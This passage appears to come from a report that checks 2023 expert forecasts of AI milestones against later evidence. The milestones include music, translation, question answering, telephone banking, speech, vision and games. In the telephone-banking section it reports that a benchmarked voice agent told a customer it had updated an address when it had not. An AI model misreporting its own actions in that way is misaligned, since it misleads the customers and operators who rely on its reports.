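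The Korean ballad did better still, holding No. 1 on Melon's chart for three days in a row, according to The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026). South Korea has one of the world's most competitive pop industries, and a song that can top a general chart there is probably good enough for 40th place in the United States, although three days on one service is a lesser feat than a week on the Hot 100 and Korean listeners have different tastes from American ones. American listeners have taken to AI songs too. The headline of Wexler (2026), *The ‘Puerto Rico Song’ Is the Song of the Summer*, refers to one that spread widely online in June.

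These few successes come from an enormous number of attempts. People upload tens of thousands of AI-generated songs to streaming services every day (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). Even 20,000 a day would be more than seven million a year. A typical AI song, like a typical human one, is clearly nowhere near the Top 40, but a lab could generate thousands of songs and keep only those that test listeners liked best.

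The charts may soon stop providing evidence about this task. In August 2026 Australia's recording industry association barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts, according to Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026). Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, want similar rules worldwide. Under their proposal, a song could chart only if a person had mainly created it, any AI tool involved had a licence for its training music, and nobody had manipulated the streaming figures. If Billboard adopted these rules, a song made entirely by AI could be the most popular in America and still not appear in the Top 40. The task would be unaffected, since it requires only a song good enough for the Top 40, but graders would have to use raw streaming figures instead of the charts.

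The verdict is **disputed**. No AI-generated song has clearly reached the US Top 40, and the one that came closest had a known performer who denies that AI made it. The task is probably feasible already, which would make the predicted date of about 2028 to 2030 a few years late.

### Imitating a particular artist

One task is to pass off a song as a particular artist's new work, and Grace and colleagues give Taylor Swift as an example. The song does not have to chart. The predicted date is 2028.

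In April 2023, six months before the survey, an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd. It spread quickly before Universal had it removed from streaming services. A person had written and performed the song and used AI only to change the voice, whereas the task requires AI to produce the whole song, with the kind of melody and lyrics the artist would choose. A fan who knows every Taylor Swift album might accept the voice but notice that the lyrics don't sound like hers.

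Public listening tests have mostly measured something easier, which is whether people can tell AI music from human music. The streaming company Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos ran the largest well-known test in 2025. They played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries and asked which were fully AI-generated, and 97% failed to classify all three correctly. Random guessing would have given about one in eight people a perfect score, well above the actual 3%, so participants were evidently mistaking AI music for human music or the reverse, not just failing to hear a difference. With only three tracks, though, the result may reflect those particular songs as much as AI music in general. The participants were also members of the public, not experienced listeners, and they weren't comparing an imitation with the artist it imitated.

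A proper test would be awkward to arrange. The artist's real song has to be new, because fans would recognise anything already released. Testers would need access to unreleased recordings, probably with help from the artist's label, and all three major labels sued the AI music generators Suno and Udio in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Warner has since settled with both companies and Universal with Udio, so such a test may become easier.

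Once the recordings were available, researchers could play experienced fans one real song and one AI song in random order and ask which was real. If the fans were right about half the time over 400 answers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The answers would have to cover many pairs of songs, since a single lucky imitation would prove little. Listening conditions would also matter, because someone who hears a song once through a phone will miss flaws that a producer would catch on good headphones.

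The verdict is **disputed**. AI can generate complete songs that ordinary listeners take for human work, and it can copy a famous voice, but whether experienced listeners can tell an AI song from a particular artist's work still needs a direct test. The forecast of 2028 is plausible. Vara's experiment with prose suggests that training on one artist's complete works could make a large difference, and a lab with the rights to a singer's recordings could try the same with music.

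## Answering questions, writing essays and translating text

AI has met four of these six tasks: looking up simple facts, answering questions with no settled answer, writing a high-school history essay, and translating between popular languages. It is disputed whether AI answers open-ended factual questions better than an expert, and it has not yet matched a team of experts at translating a newly discovered language. The predicted date for that last task is between about 2030 and 2033, while the dates for the other five are 2028 or earlier. People who graded the 2016 forecasts had counted several of those five tasks as met before the 2023 survey began.

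### Questions with a short answer

For this task, AI has to answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than an expert on the topic who can search the web. Grace and colleagues gave respondents example questions, including one about which substance in oleander plants is poisonous.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, published in 2024, is a common test of this skill. It has 4,326 short questions, which contractors wrote to be hard for models to answer from memory. GPT-4o got 38% of them right without the web and 90% with it. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported 97.1% for a model that could search. When OpenAI had another contractor answer 1,000 of the questions, 94.4% of the answers matched the official ones. About half of the mismatches came from faults in the questions or official answers, so a perfect researcher would score about 97%.

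Two harder tests also allow comparisons with people. BrowseComp, also from OpenAI, consists of questions whose answers are easy to check but very hard to find. The contractors who attempted them had no AI tools and could give up on a question after two hours. LitQA2, from the research group FutureHouse, covers details in the main text of recent biology papers. Biologists with internet access took this test, as did FutureHouse's system, PaperQA2.

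| Test | People searching the web | AI searching the web |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 94% | 97% (DeepSeek, 2025) |
| BrowseComp | 25% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
| LitQA2, all questions | 68% | 66% (PaperQA2, 2024) |
| LitQA2, questions attempted | 74% | 85% (PaperQA2, 2024) |

Only the LitQA2 participants were experts on the topic, and LitQA2's questions are much harder than the task requires. But expertise probably helps less with questions that anyone can look up, so the SimpleQA contractor is a reasonable stand-in for an expert.

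AI has to make fewer mistakes than an expert here, but the word "any" doesn't mean it has to be perfect. The difference is hard to measure when both are nearly always right. If an expert gets 98% of easy questions right and AI gets 99%, a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the gap. Some questions also have more than one defensible answer. Another of the survey's examples is the question of how many lizard species live in Great Britain, which depends on whether introduced species count.

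Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem than scattered ones. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers to news questions from four popular AI assistants, and 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as outdated information. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after his death, a fact a person could look up in seconds. But the journalists used the free versions, and a lab could largely avoid this mistake by making its system search before every answer. The verdict is **met** because the best systems with web access do at least as well as people on easy questions and far better on hard ones.

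### Open-ended and unsettled questions

The second question-answering task has the same standard but uses questions that need explanations, such as one about when home insurance covers a new roof. These questions have no single right answer, so people have to judge which answer is better.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI ran one such comparison with OpenScholar, a system that searches scientific papers and writes an answer with citations. Experts wrote answers to research questions, and other experts preferred the answers from the version of OpenScholar that used GPT-4o 70% of the time. OpenAI asked doctors to improve on its models' answers to health questions. The doctors improved on the answers of models from September 2024 but not on those of models from April 2025.

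Both results may overstate how good the AI answers were. OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the experts', and OpenAI's scoring gives credit for each useful point, which also favours length. A reader may prefer a thorough answer without noticing that one of its details is wrong. The questions also came from science and medicine, whereas the task covers subjects as varied as insurance and household wiring. The verdict is **disputed** because AI has beaten experts in some fields, but nobody has compared them on a broad set of everyday questions and checked the facts carefully. I expect AI would win such a comparison now.

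The third question task has a lower standard, because AI only has to give "good answers" to factual questions that have no definite answer and doesn't have to beat anyone. The survey's examples include whether the thylacine, a striped Australian marsupial, is extinct. A good answer would include the facts that the last known one died in a zoo in 1936, that nobody has confirmed a sighting since, and that researchers disagree about how long some survived in the wild. GPT-4 could write an answer like that before the survey took place, and OpenScholar's results suggest that AI can also do well on unsettled research questions. Models' answers sometimes lean towards whatever the user seems to believe, which is a weakness on questions like these, but it doesn't make their answers bad in general. The verdict is **met**.

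### A high-school history essay

The essay has to earn high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. The survey's example question is how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution.

AI was already getting high marks in 2023. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which high-school students take for college credit, and 4 in world history. Essays make up 40% of the US history exam, and people experienced in grading such essays marked GPT-4's. In another experiment that year, Steffen Herbold and colleagues had teachers grade essays on 90 topics without telling them who had written each one. The teachers gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks than the students' essays, although these were argumentative essays on general topics.

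Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading ran a more realistic test. They submitted GPT-4's answers to online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students, without telling the markers about the experiment. The markers raised no concerns about 94% of the submissions, and on average they gave GPT-4's answers higher grades than those of real students. The real students did better only in the final-year module. A high-school history essay is a different task, but it is probably easier than a university psychology exam.

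Plagiarism detectors look for passages that match published text or other students' work. A language model usually writes new sentences, so detectors find little to match. In early 2023, Mohammad Khalil and Erkan Er ran 50 ChatGPT essays through two detectors, and 40 of the essays had a similarity score of 20% or less. Common phrases and quotations can produce similar scores in honest work.

AI-text detectors, by contrast, estimate from patterns in the wording whether a machine wrote a text, even if every sentence is new. Turnitin, which sells both kinds of software to schools, reports the two results separately. An essay flagged by an AI-text detector may break a school's rules, but that doesn't make it fail the survey's task. The verdict is **met**.

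### Translating popular languages

The translation task compares AI with someone who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator. It covers "most types of text" and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

The best evidence comes from WMT, a yearly conference that compares translation systems on new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluations for 16 language pairs. The texts included news, social media posts, speech and fiction, and for three of these types the organisers picked passages that a model predicted would be hard to translate. For most pairs, professional translators marked the errors in each human and machine translation, then scored it from 0 to 100. The table compares the scores of the human translations with those of the best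 AI system for seven of the pairs.

| From English into | Human translation | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

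Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was at least as good as the human translation in 10 of the 16 language pairs. The human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that they were in the top group for 7 of 11 pairs a year earlier.

These professional translations may fall short of the best human work, because they hadn't gone through the checks that a published book or a legal document gets. Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, told the trade publication Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable and that the translators struggle with fatigue and time pressure. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has overtaken skilled translators, but it matters less here because the survey's standard is an untrained bilingual, who would probably do worse than a tired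 professional.

AI is weaker in languages with fewer speakers. In Icelandic, the best system scored ten points below the human translation, and Claude 4 scored only 47.8. The Maasai scores are hard to interpret because even the human translation scored less than 10 out of 100 and the annotators barely agreed. Dialects can also be difficult. Half of the 18 human-evaluated systems scored below 4 in Egyptian Arabic, perhaps because they wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect. But GPT-4.1 came within two points of the human translation, and the task requires only one system that works.

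Human evaluation is important because automatic scores can mislead. The translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in every language pair except one, but people ranked it considerably lower. Its developers had trained it to do well on similar automatic measures. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the 2026 entries automatically, so its results need the same caution. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table, while those that people made by correcting machine output came top with 1.3. This may mean that people can still improve on AI's translations, or that the AI grader gives higher scores to text that began as machine output.

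#### Sentences chosen to make AI fail

There are still sentences that nearly every system mistranslates. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collected 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages. They accepted an example only if all but two of up to ten systems failed it. One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses.

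Each example comes with rules that a correct translation must satisfy. On 911 of the hardest examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37% to 44%, depending on which model checked the translations, and Google Translate passed less than 4%. The models mostly fail to detect the difficulty. When Zouhar and colleagues put the rules in the prompt, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%.

People can also miss these difficulties. In a smaller test, 22 people fluent in both languages scored translations of 317 examples. They gave the human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After reading the rules, they gave them 91 and 68. The human translators had also written the rules, so they knew what to watch for. An untrained bilingual person might make some of the same mistakes as AI.

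These examples are also weak evidence of how well AI translates ordinary text, because contributors chose them for their difficulty. The task covers only "most types of text", so AI can meet it and still get some puns and misleading sentences wrong. The verdict is **met**, because AI translates Czech and Chinese at least as well as hurried professionals, and Arabic nearly as well.

### A newly discovered language

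In the last task, AI must translate a text from a difficult, unknown language into English as well as a team of human experts would. It gets one other document in both languages, which contains every word of the text. A related task replaces the document with subtitled films.

The survey compares the document to the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. French soldiers found the stone in 1799, and Jean-François Champollion published his breakthrough in reading hieroglyphs in 1822. Champollion also knew Coptic, a later form of Egyptian, but a team translating a new language might have no known related language to help them.

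The closest experiment used Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In September 2023, just before the survey, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. One of the researchers learnt Kalamang from the same materials for comparison. The scores below measure how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

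| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the whole book, 2025 | 46.7 | 50.8 |
| Human learner | 51.6 | 57.0 |

Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. It still did worse than the learner when translating into English, which is the direction in the survey question.

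A grammar book gives far more help than a single parallel text. For example, the Kalamang sentence "Bal se sorat koraru" means "The dog has bitten the fish." The book splits "sorat" into "sor", meaning fish, and "at", which marks the object of the verb. Someone with only a parallel text would have to work this out. They might notice that "anat" means "me" in a sentence about sending someone money, and guess that the shared ending marks the object. But the verb in that sentence, "kamatet", also contains "at", so they would need more examples to be sure where the ending applies. The book also labels every part of each example. Without these labels, a word that occurs only once could correspond to almost anything in the matching English sentence.

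The difference may matter less to a language model than to a person. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested the book's translated examples and its explanations separately, and found that nearly all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. This suggests the models were already learning mostly from parallel text, though from hundreds of short, well-chosen sentences instead of one continuous document.

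Puzzles from linguistics olympiads are closer in form, since contestants get a few translated sentences in an unfamiliar language and have to translate new ones. On LingOly, a collection of these puzzles, the best model in 2024 got only 39% of the harder questions right. Reasoning is one of the areas where AI has improved fastest since then, so this result and the Kalamang scores probably understate what current AI can do.

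The verdict is **not met**, because the models did worse than one human learner on an easier version of the task, and the survey's version requires matching a team of experts. A new test would be cheap. Kalamang is no longer ideal, since its grammar is online and newer models may have trained on it. Linguists could invent a difficult language, keep it offline, and give the same document to a model and a team of experts. I would not be surprised if AI won, which would make the predicted date several years too late.

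## Speech, telephone banking, images and video

AI has met two of these seven tasks: transcribing accented speech in noise, and turning a short video into a realistic view of the same scene from a new angle. It has not yet matched human operators at telephone banking. The other four are disputed: reading text aloud like a voice actor, translating a language learnt only from subtitled films, grouping unfamiliar kinds of object, and recognising an object after seeing one picture of it. The predicted dates are between about 2028 and 2030 for one-picture recognition and new-angle video, and 2028 or earlier for the other five tasks.

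### Telephone banking

For the telephone banking task, AI has to match human operators at serving callers, and it must not annoy customers any more than a person would. It also has to handle one-off requests, for example from a customer who needs a replacement card or wants to know how part of the bank's website works.

The best-known test of such skills, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), covers other industries. It had voice agents take 278 simulated calls to a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, with a language model using a synthetic voice to play the customer. After each call, the test compared the company's database with the correct result, so an agent that only sounded helpful failed. The realistic version added background noise, varied accents, dropped audio and interruptions.

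In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, but voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed only 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% in realistic calls. The voice agents got stuck most often when checking the caller's identity, because they misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out. One agent told a customer that it had updated an address when it had not. Accents alone cut xAI's success rate on the shop's calls from 48% to 30%, but Google's fell by only one percentage point.

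Voice agents have improved very quickly since then. These scores for realistic calls come from Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*:

| System | Shop | Airline | Telecoms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime 1.0 | 36% | 36% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-Realtime 2 | 47% | 58% | 22% | 42% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 62% | 66% | 74% | 67% |
| Jarvis-Audio | 68% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| GPT Live 1 with GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 82% | 84% | 82% |

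Sierra, which developed the test and sells such agents, dates the 30% to August 2025 and the 67% to April 2026 in its post *𝜏-voice*. By October the best voice agent was within a few points of GPT-5's score in text.

Much of this progress may come from the software around the models. Many voice agents use a fast model to talk to the caller and a slower one to carry out requests, and the slower one can finish a request after the caller has changed their mind. Wang and colleagues wrote software that checks whether each request is still current. When they used it in place of an existing system, with the same models, completed calls rose from 29 to 192 out of 278. A bank's developers could make similar gains without waiting for a better model.

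Simulated callers may be easier to deal with than real ones. Ray and colleagues say theirs are more patient than real customers and have perfect memories. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people, including their hesitations and corrections. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-Realtime passed 60 of these 100 recordings and their own system passed 69, but the recordings were short requests rather than whole calls.

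#### Unusual requests at a bank

Banking seems to be much harder than these industries. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has 97 customer-service tasks for an invented bank with 698 documents on its products, rules and procedures. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and nearly ten actions in the bank's systems.

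The agents worked in text, so they couldn't mishear anyone, but the best one, using GPT-5.2, still completed only 25.5% of the tasks. No agent completed more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four of four attempts. An agent with a 25.5% chance on every task would succeed four times in a row only 0.4% of the time, so the agents must have been fairly reliable on a few tasks and almost always failed on many others. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents the documents they needed, the best score was still only 39.7%, so finding the right documents was only part of the problem.

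In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* (2026) still put the published results of leading models at around 25%. Today's models would probably do considerably better, because voice agents' scores have risen so fast. The test may also be unfair to AI, because the agents had never seen this bank's rules, whereas a bank trains its operators for weeks. Nobody has published a human score on the test, and experienced operators would also get some of the tasks wrong.

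The survey's website example adds another difficulty, because the agent has to talk the customer through the steps instead of doing them itself. *DuplexWorld* (2026) reports that in an earlier text version of the telecoms test, success fell by 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide a user this way.

A bot can handle most of a bank's calls and still fail this task. The description explicitly includes one-off requests, so the bot's overall success rate is the wrong figure to compare. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 callers have routine requests, such as checking a balance, and 100 have unusual ones. A bot that resolves 98% of the routine requests and 30% of the unusual ones succeeds 91% of the time, almost as often as human operators who resolve 92% of both kinds. But the bot fails to resolve 70 of the 100 unusual requests, compared with eight for the operators.

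The 70 callers whose calls failed would probably also be annoyed. None of these tests measures customer satisfaction, but some record behaviour that people dislike. In the first τ-Voice results, Google's agent left nearly a third of callers' turns unanswered, and OpenAI's responded to almost every cough and "mm-hmm". xAI's agent interrupted callers almost once per turn, though newer systems interrupt less.

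#### What happened at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Staff disagreed, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering calls. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

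The bank reversed the cuts in August. It apologised to the staff and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

Even if the bank's figure was right, it was a weak case for cutting 45 jobs. It works out at about 44 calls per job per week, or nine a day, which is less than an hour's work at six minutes a call. The reversal doesn't show that the bot handled its calls badly, since the bank may have misjudged how many staff it needed. But Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes a spokesman describing the bot's work as "automating simple queries", so the bank wasn't using it for the unusual requests in the survey's task.

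Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, had a similar experience with a text chatbot. In 2024 it announced that the chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again.

The verdict on telephone banking is **not met**. According to Alexander, respondents in 2016 expected AI to manage it by 2022, which was too early. The 2023 forecast could still prove right, because voice agents' scores on ordinary service calls rose from 30% to 82% in just over a year.

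### Transcribing speech

The transcription task requires AI to do as well as a typical person on speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment". For *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) at the University of Hamburg asked 20 people to transcribe noisy English recordings, which they could pause and replay. In the noisiest recordings, the noise had nearly twice the power of the speech. The scores count every wrong, missing or added word as an error.

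| Transcriber | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet (Nvidia) | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 94.1% |

The participants came from diverse backgrounds, and the human score may be a little low if some weren't native speakers. The averages also don't show that Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. In the worst case, it made more than 20 errors for every word spoken. The researchers scored such transcripts as 0% accurate rather than far below zero. A person would never make this mistake, but a lab could easily detect the loop and run the transcription again.

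This experiment didn't test accents, but in 2024 Seung-Eun Kim and colleagues compared four speech recognition systems with human listeners on noisy English spoken by second-language speakers. Whisper did as well as the listeners or better. It often made different mistakes, but the survey task is only about accuracy.

People don't always agree about accented speech either. For *CARB* (2026), three English tutors judged whether the pronunciation in 402 recordings was acceptable, and all three agreed on only 68%. "A typical human" is therefore a loose standard, and AI doesn't need to understand every speaker to reach it. The verdict is **met**. OpenAI released the first version of Whisper in 2022, so the task may well have been feasible before the survey.

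### Reading aloud

The reading task requires a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's. In 2025 Nadine Lavan and colleagues played members of the public short recordings of real people and of AI copies of human voices. The listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the copies to be human. The small gap suggests that most people can't reliably hear the difference.

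The listeners weren't experts, though, and the human speakers weren't professional actors. Earlier claims of human-level speech have the same weakness. In 2022 Microsoft reported that listeners rated its NaturalSpeech system about as highly as real recordings, but those recordings came from a volunteer audiobook reader. An actor reading a tense scene changes pace and emphasis to suit the story, which is harder to imitate than clear pronunciation.

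Short clips also make the test easier for AI, because a synthetic voice that passes on one sentence could still fail on a chapter. Suppose an expert can pick out the synthetic voice 55% of the time from a single sentence. If each sentence gives an independent clue, an expert who judges 100 sentences and goes with the majority of those judgments would be right about 84% of the time.

Researchers could settle the question by playing whole pages to casting directors or audiobook producers. Listeners' accents may matter less than expected. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) reports that people rated speakers with their own accent higher on some measures, but not on how natural real human speech sounded. The verdict is **disputed** because AI voices can fool ordinary listeners, but nobody has run the test with experts.

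### Learning a language from films

In the translation task, the system gets unlimited subtitled films in a new language. It may also train on other languages, but it gets no dictionary, grammar or other text in the new one. The task's wording doesn't make clear which language the subtitles are in. English subtitles would translate every line of dialogue, but if the subtitles are in the new language, the system has to work out what the words mean from what happens on screen, which is much harder.

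AI can already learn in roughly the easier way. OpenAI trained Whisper partly on 125,000 hours of foreign speech from the internet paired with English text, much like subtitled video. Training on other languages also helps, even when there is little material in the new language. In 2019 Sameer Bansal and colleagues trained a system to translate spoken Spanish on 20 hours of translated recordings. Its score on a standard translation measure rose from 10.8 to 20.2 when they trained it to transcribe English beforehand.

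Commercial systems now cover many languages. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced live translation from more than 70 languages. But developers train these products on whatever data they can find, so they don't show what a system could learn from films alone. Subtitles are also imperfect because they shorten what people say and sometimes fall out of sync with the sound.

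The verdict is **disputed**. AI can learn to translate speech from recordings paired with text, and the task sets no minimum quality, but nobody has tested it on a language that appears in its training data only through films. A lab could run this test by removing one language from a model's training data and adding back only films in that language.

### Recognising new kinds of object

In the grouping task, an AI system trains on labelled pictures of some kinds of object and then has to sort pictures of completely different kinds. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for pictures of the same kind more similar. If the network has learnt useful features such as shape and texture, pictures of the same new kind should also get similar lists. A simple program can then group them without needing labels.

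In 2022 Sagar Vaze and colleagues tested this on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The system had labels for 50 of the classes and put 66% of the pictures from the other 50 in the right group. Another team raised this to 78% the next year. But both teams started with a network that had already trained without labels on the whole of ImageNet, including many pictures of the "new" classes.

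Recognising an object from one labelled picture has the same problem. In a common test, a model sees one picture from each of five new classes and must match further pictures to them. A 2017 system that had never seen the classes got 49% right. By 2022 Shell Xu Hu and colleagues had reached 95%, again with a network that had trained on ImageNet without labels. The newer network was also better designed, so it is hard to say how much the earlier exposure to ImageNet helped.

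It is even harder to tell whether a model meets the condition if it has trained on billions of captioned pictures. The survey gives the example of learning to recognise a platypus from a single image. A current model has trained on thousands of captioned pictures of platypuses, so it could name the animal without the example. Removing every platypus from the training data would take a lot of work, and some would probably be missed. It would be easier to make new objects, show the model one photograph of each, and test whether it recognises them when they are hidden in kitchens, gardens and shop windows.

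The varied scenes matter because models used to depend heavily on familiar viewpoints and backgrounds. For the 2019 test ObjectNet, Andrei Barbu and colleagues photographed household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its back. Leading models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. By 2022 a Google model trained on billions of pictures scored 83% on ObjectNet, so this weakness has shrunk a lot, at least for familiar objects.

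Both verdicts are **disputed**. AI is good at both tasks when it may have seen the objects before, but the strongest results don't meet the requirement that the objects be new. The fair condition is that the model hasn't seen this particular kind of object, not that it has seen almost nothing, since people bring years of visual experience to a new object. A current model would probably do well with made-up objects, which would put both forecasts a few years late.

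### Video from a new angle

In the last task, AI uses a short video to build a 3D model of a scene and make a realistic video of it from a substantially different angle. The survey's example is a walk through a house along a very different path from the original video's.

One common method, Gaussian splatting, first works out where the camera was in each frame by following the same points from frame to frame. It then fills the space with millions of soft, coloured blobs. To find the colour C of a pixel, it goes through the blobs along that line of sight, starting with the nearest:

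C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is a blob's colour and α its opacity, from 0 for invisible to 1 for solid. A solid blob hides everything behind it, because the factor (1 − α) becomes zero. The program adjusts the blobs until the rendered pictures match the frames of the video. It can then render the scene from a new camera position.

The result can look perfect from the original camera path and bad from another. If the camera only ever faced a white wall, for example, a white blob floating in front of the wall matches every frame but looks like a smudge from the side. Many tests miss this because the frames they hold back were filmed from almost the same positions as the frames used to build the model. In 2023 Frederik Warburg and colleagues filmed each scene along two separate paths, used one to build the model and the other to test it, and found many such smudges.

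Reconstruction also leaves holes where the camera didn't record the scene. Generative models fill these with plausible detail based on other scenes in their training data. Google's CAT3D (2024), for example, starts with a few pictures, generates dozens of views from other positions, and builds a 3D model from all of them. In November 2025 World Labs released Marble, which can turn a short video into a 3D scene that users can film from new angles.

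A model's guesses about what the camera didn't see may be wrong. If a video never shows what is behind a sofa, one model might put a lamp there and another a bookcase. Both new videos could be realistic, but at most one would match the real room. A person who had seen only the original video couldn't do any better, so it makes sense to require accuracy for the parts the camera saw and only realism for the rest.

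The verdict is **met** because current tools turn short videos into 3D scenes and produce realistic views from quite different positions. A grader who wanted a direct comparison with a second real video of a house could call it disputed. The forecast of about 2028 to 2030 was at least two years too late.

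## Video games, Go and poker

AI has done two of these eight tasks: playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and outscoring professional testers at Atari games. It has not yet beaten the best StarCraft II players when playing from video of the screen, or the best human players at new Angry Birds levels. Three tasks are disputed: learning Atari games in 20 minutes, playing an unfamiliar computer game as well as a novice, and explaining a machine's moves to a layperson. The Go task is untested.

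Several of the closest results date from before the 2023 survey, because DeepMind and OpenAI put a lot of money into games until about 2020 and then concentrated on language models. The table compares the 2023 forecasts with the median answers from 2016, as Levermore lists them. The two surveys used different methods to combine answers, so small differences between their forecasts mean little.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Verdict |
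|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Not met |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 2021 | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Not met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | ≈ 2028 or earlier | Disputed |
| Beat the best Go players after as many games as they have played | about 2025 | ≈ 2030–2033 | Untested |
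| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | ≈ 2028–2030 | Met |
| Play a random new game as well as a novice | 2026 | ≈ 2028–2030 | Disputed |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layperson | 2026 | ≈ 2030–2033 | Disputed |

All eight 2016 dates have passed. By early 2023, Levermore had concluded that AI was progressing more slowly than respondents had expected in games and robotics, and faster in text and code.

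### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they can see the enemy only where they have units or buildings nearby. The task is to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen".

DeepMind's AlphaStar came closest, in 2019. It learnt first from nearly a million recorded human games and then by playing in a league of AI opponents. Its main agents played current and past versions of themselves, concentrating on the opponents they found hardest to beat (*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, 2025).

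In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. But this version could see everything its units saw across the whole map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. A version that had to use a camera lost its one live game against Grzegorz Komincz, one of the two professionals.

DeepMind's final version, in October 2019, used an in-game camera and had a limit on how fast it could act. It ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's official European ladder, but below the best professionals.

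AlphaStar also received a list of units with their types, positions and health directly from the game, rather than seeing the screen. To work from video, it would have had to tell overlapping units apart, read the small map in the corner and notice the faint shimmer of an invisible enemy. Computer vision has improved so much since 2019 that this is probably no longer a serious obstacle. Speed may be a bigger obstacle, because professionals perform several actions a second and a large general model can take many seconds to choose one. A lab would probably have to train a smaller, faster network for the game.

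Later tests with language models have been much easier. *Orak* (2025) paused StarCraft II while the models generated their moves, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each won all four matches against the game's built-in opponent. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) also used built-in opponents, and the newest model it tested was GPT-4o.

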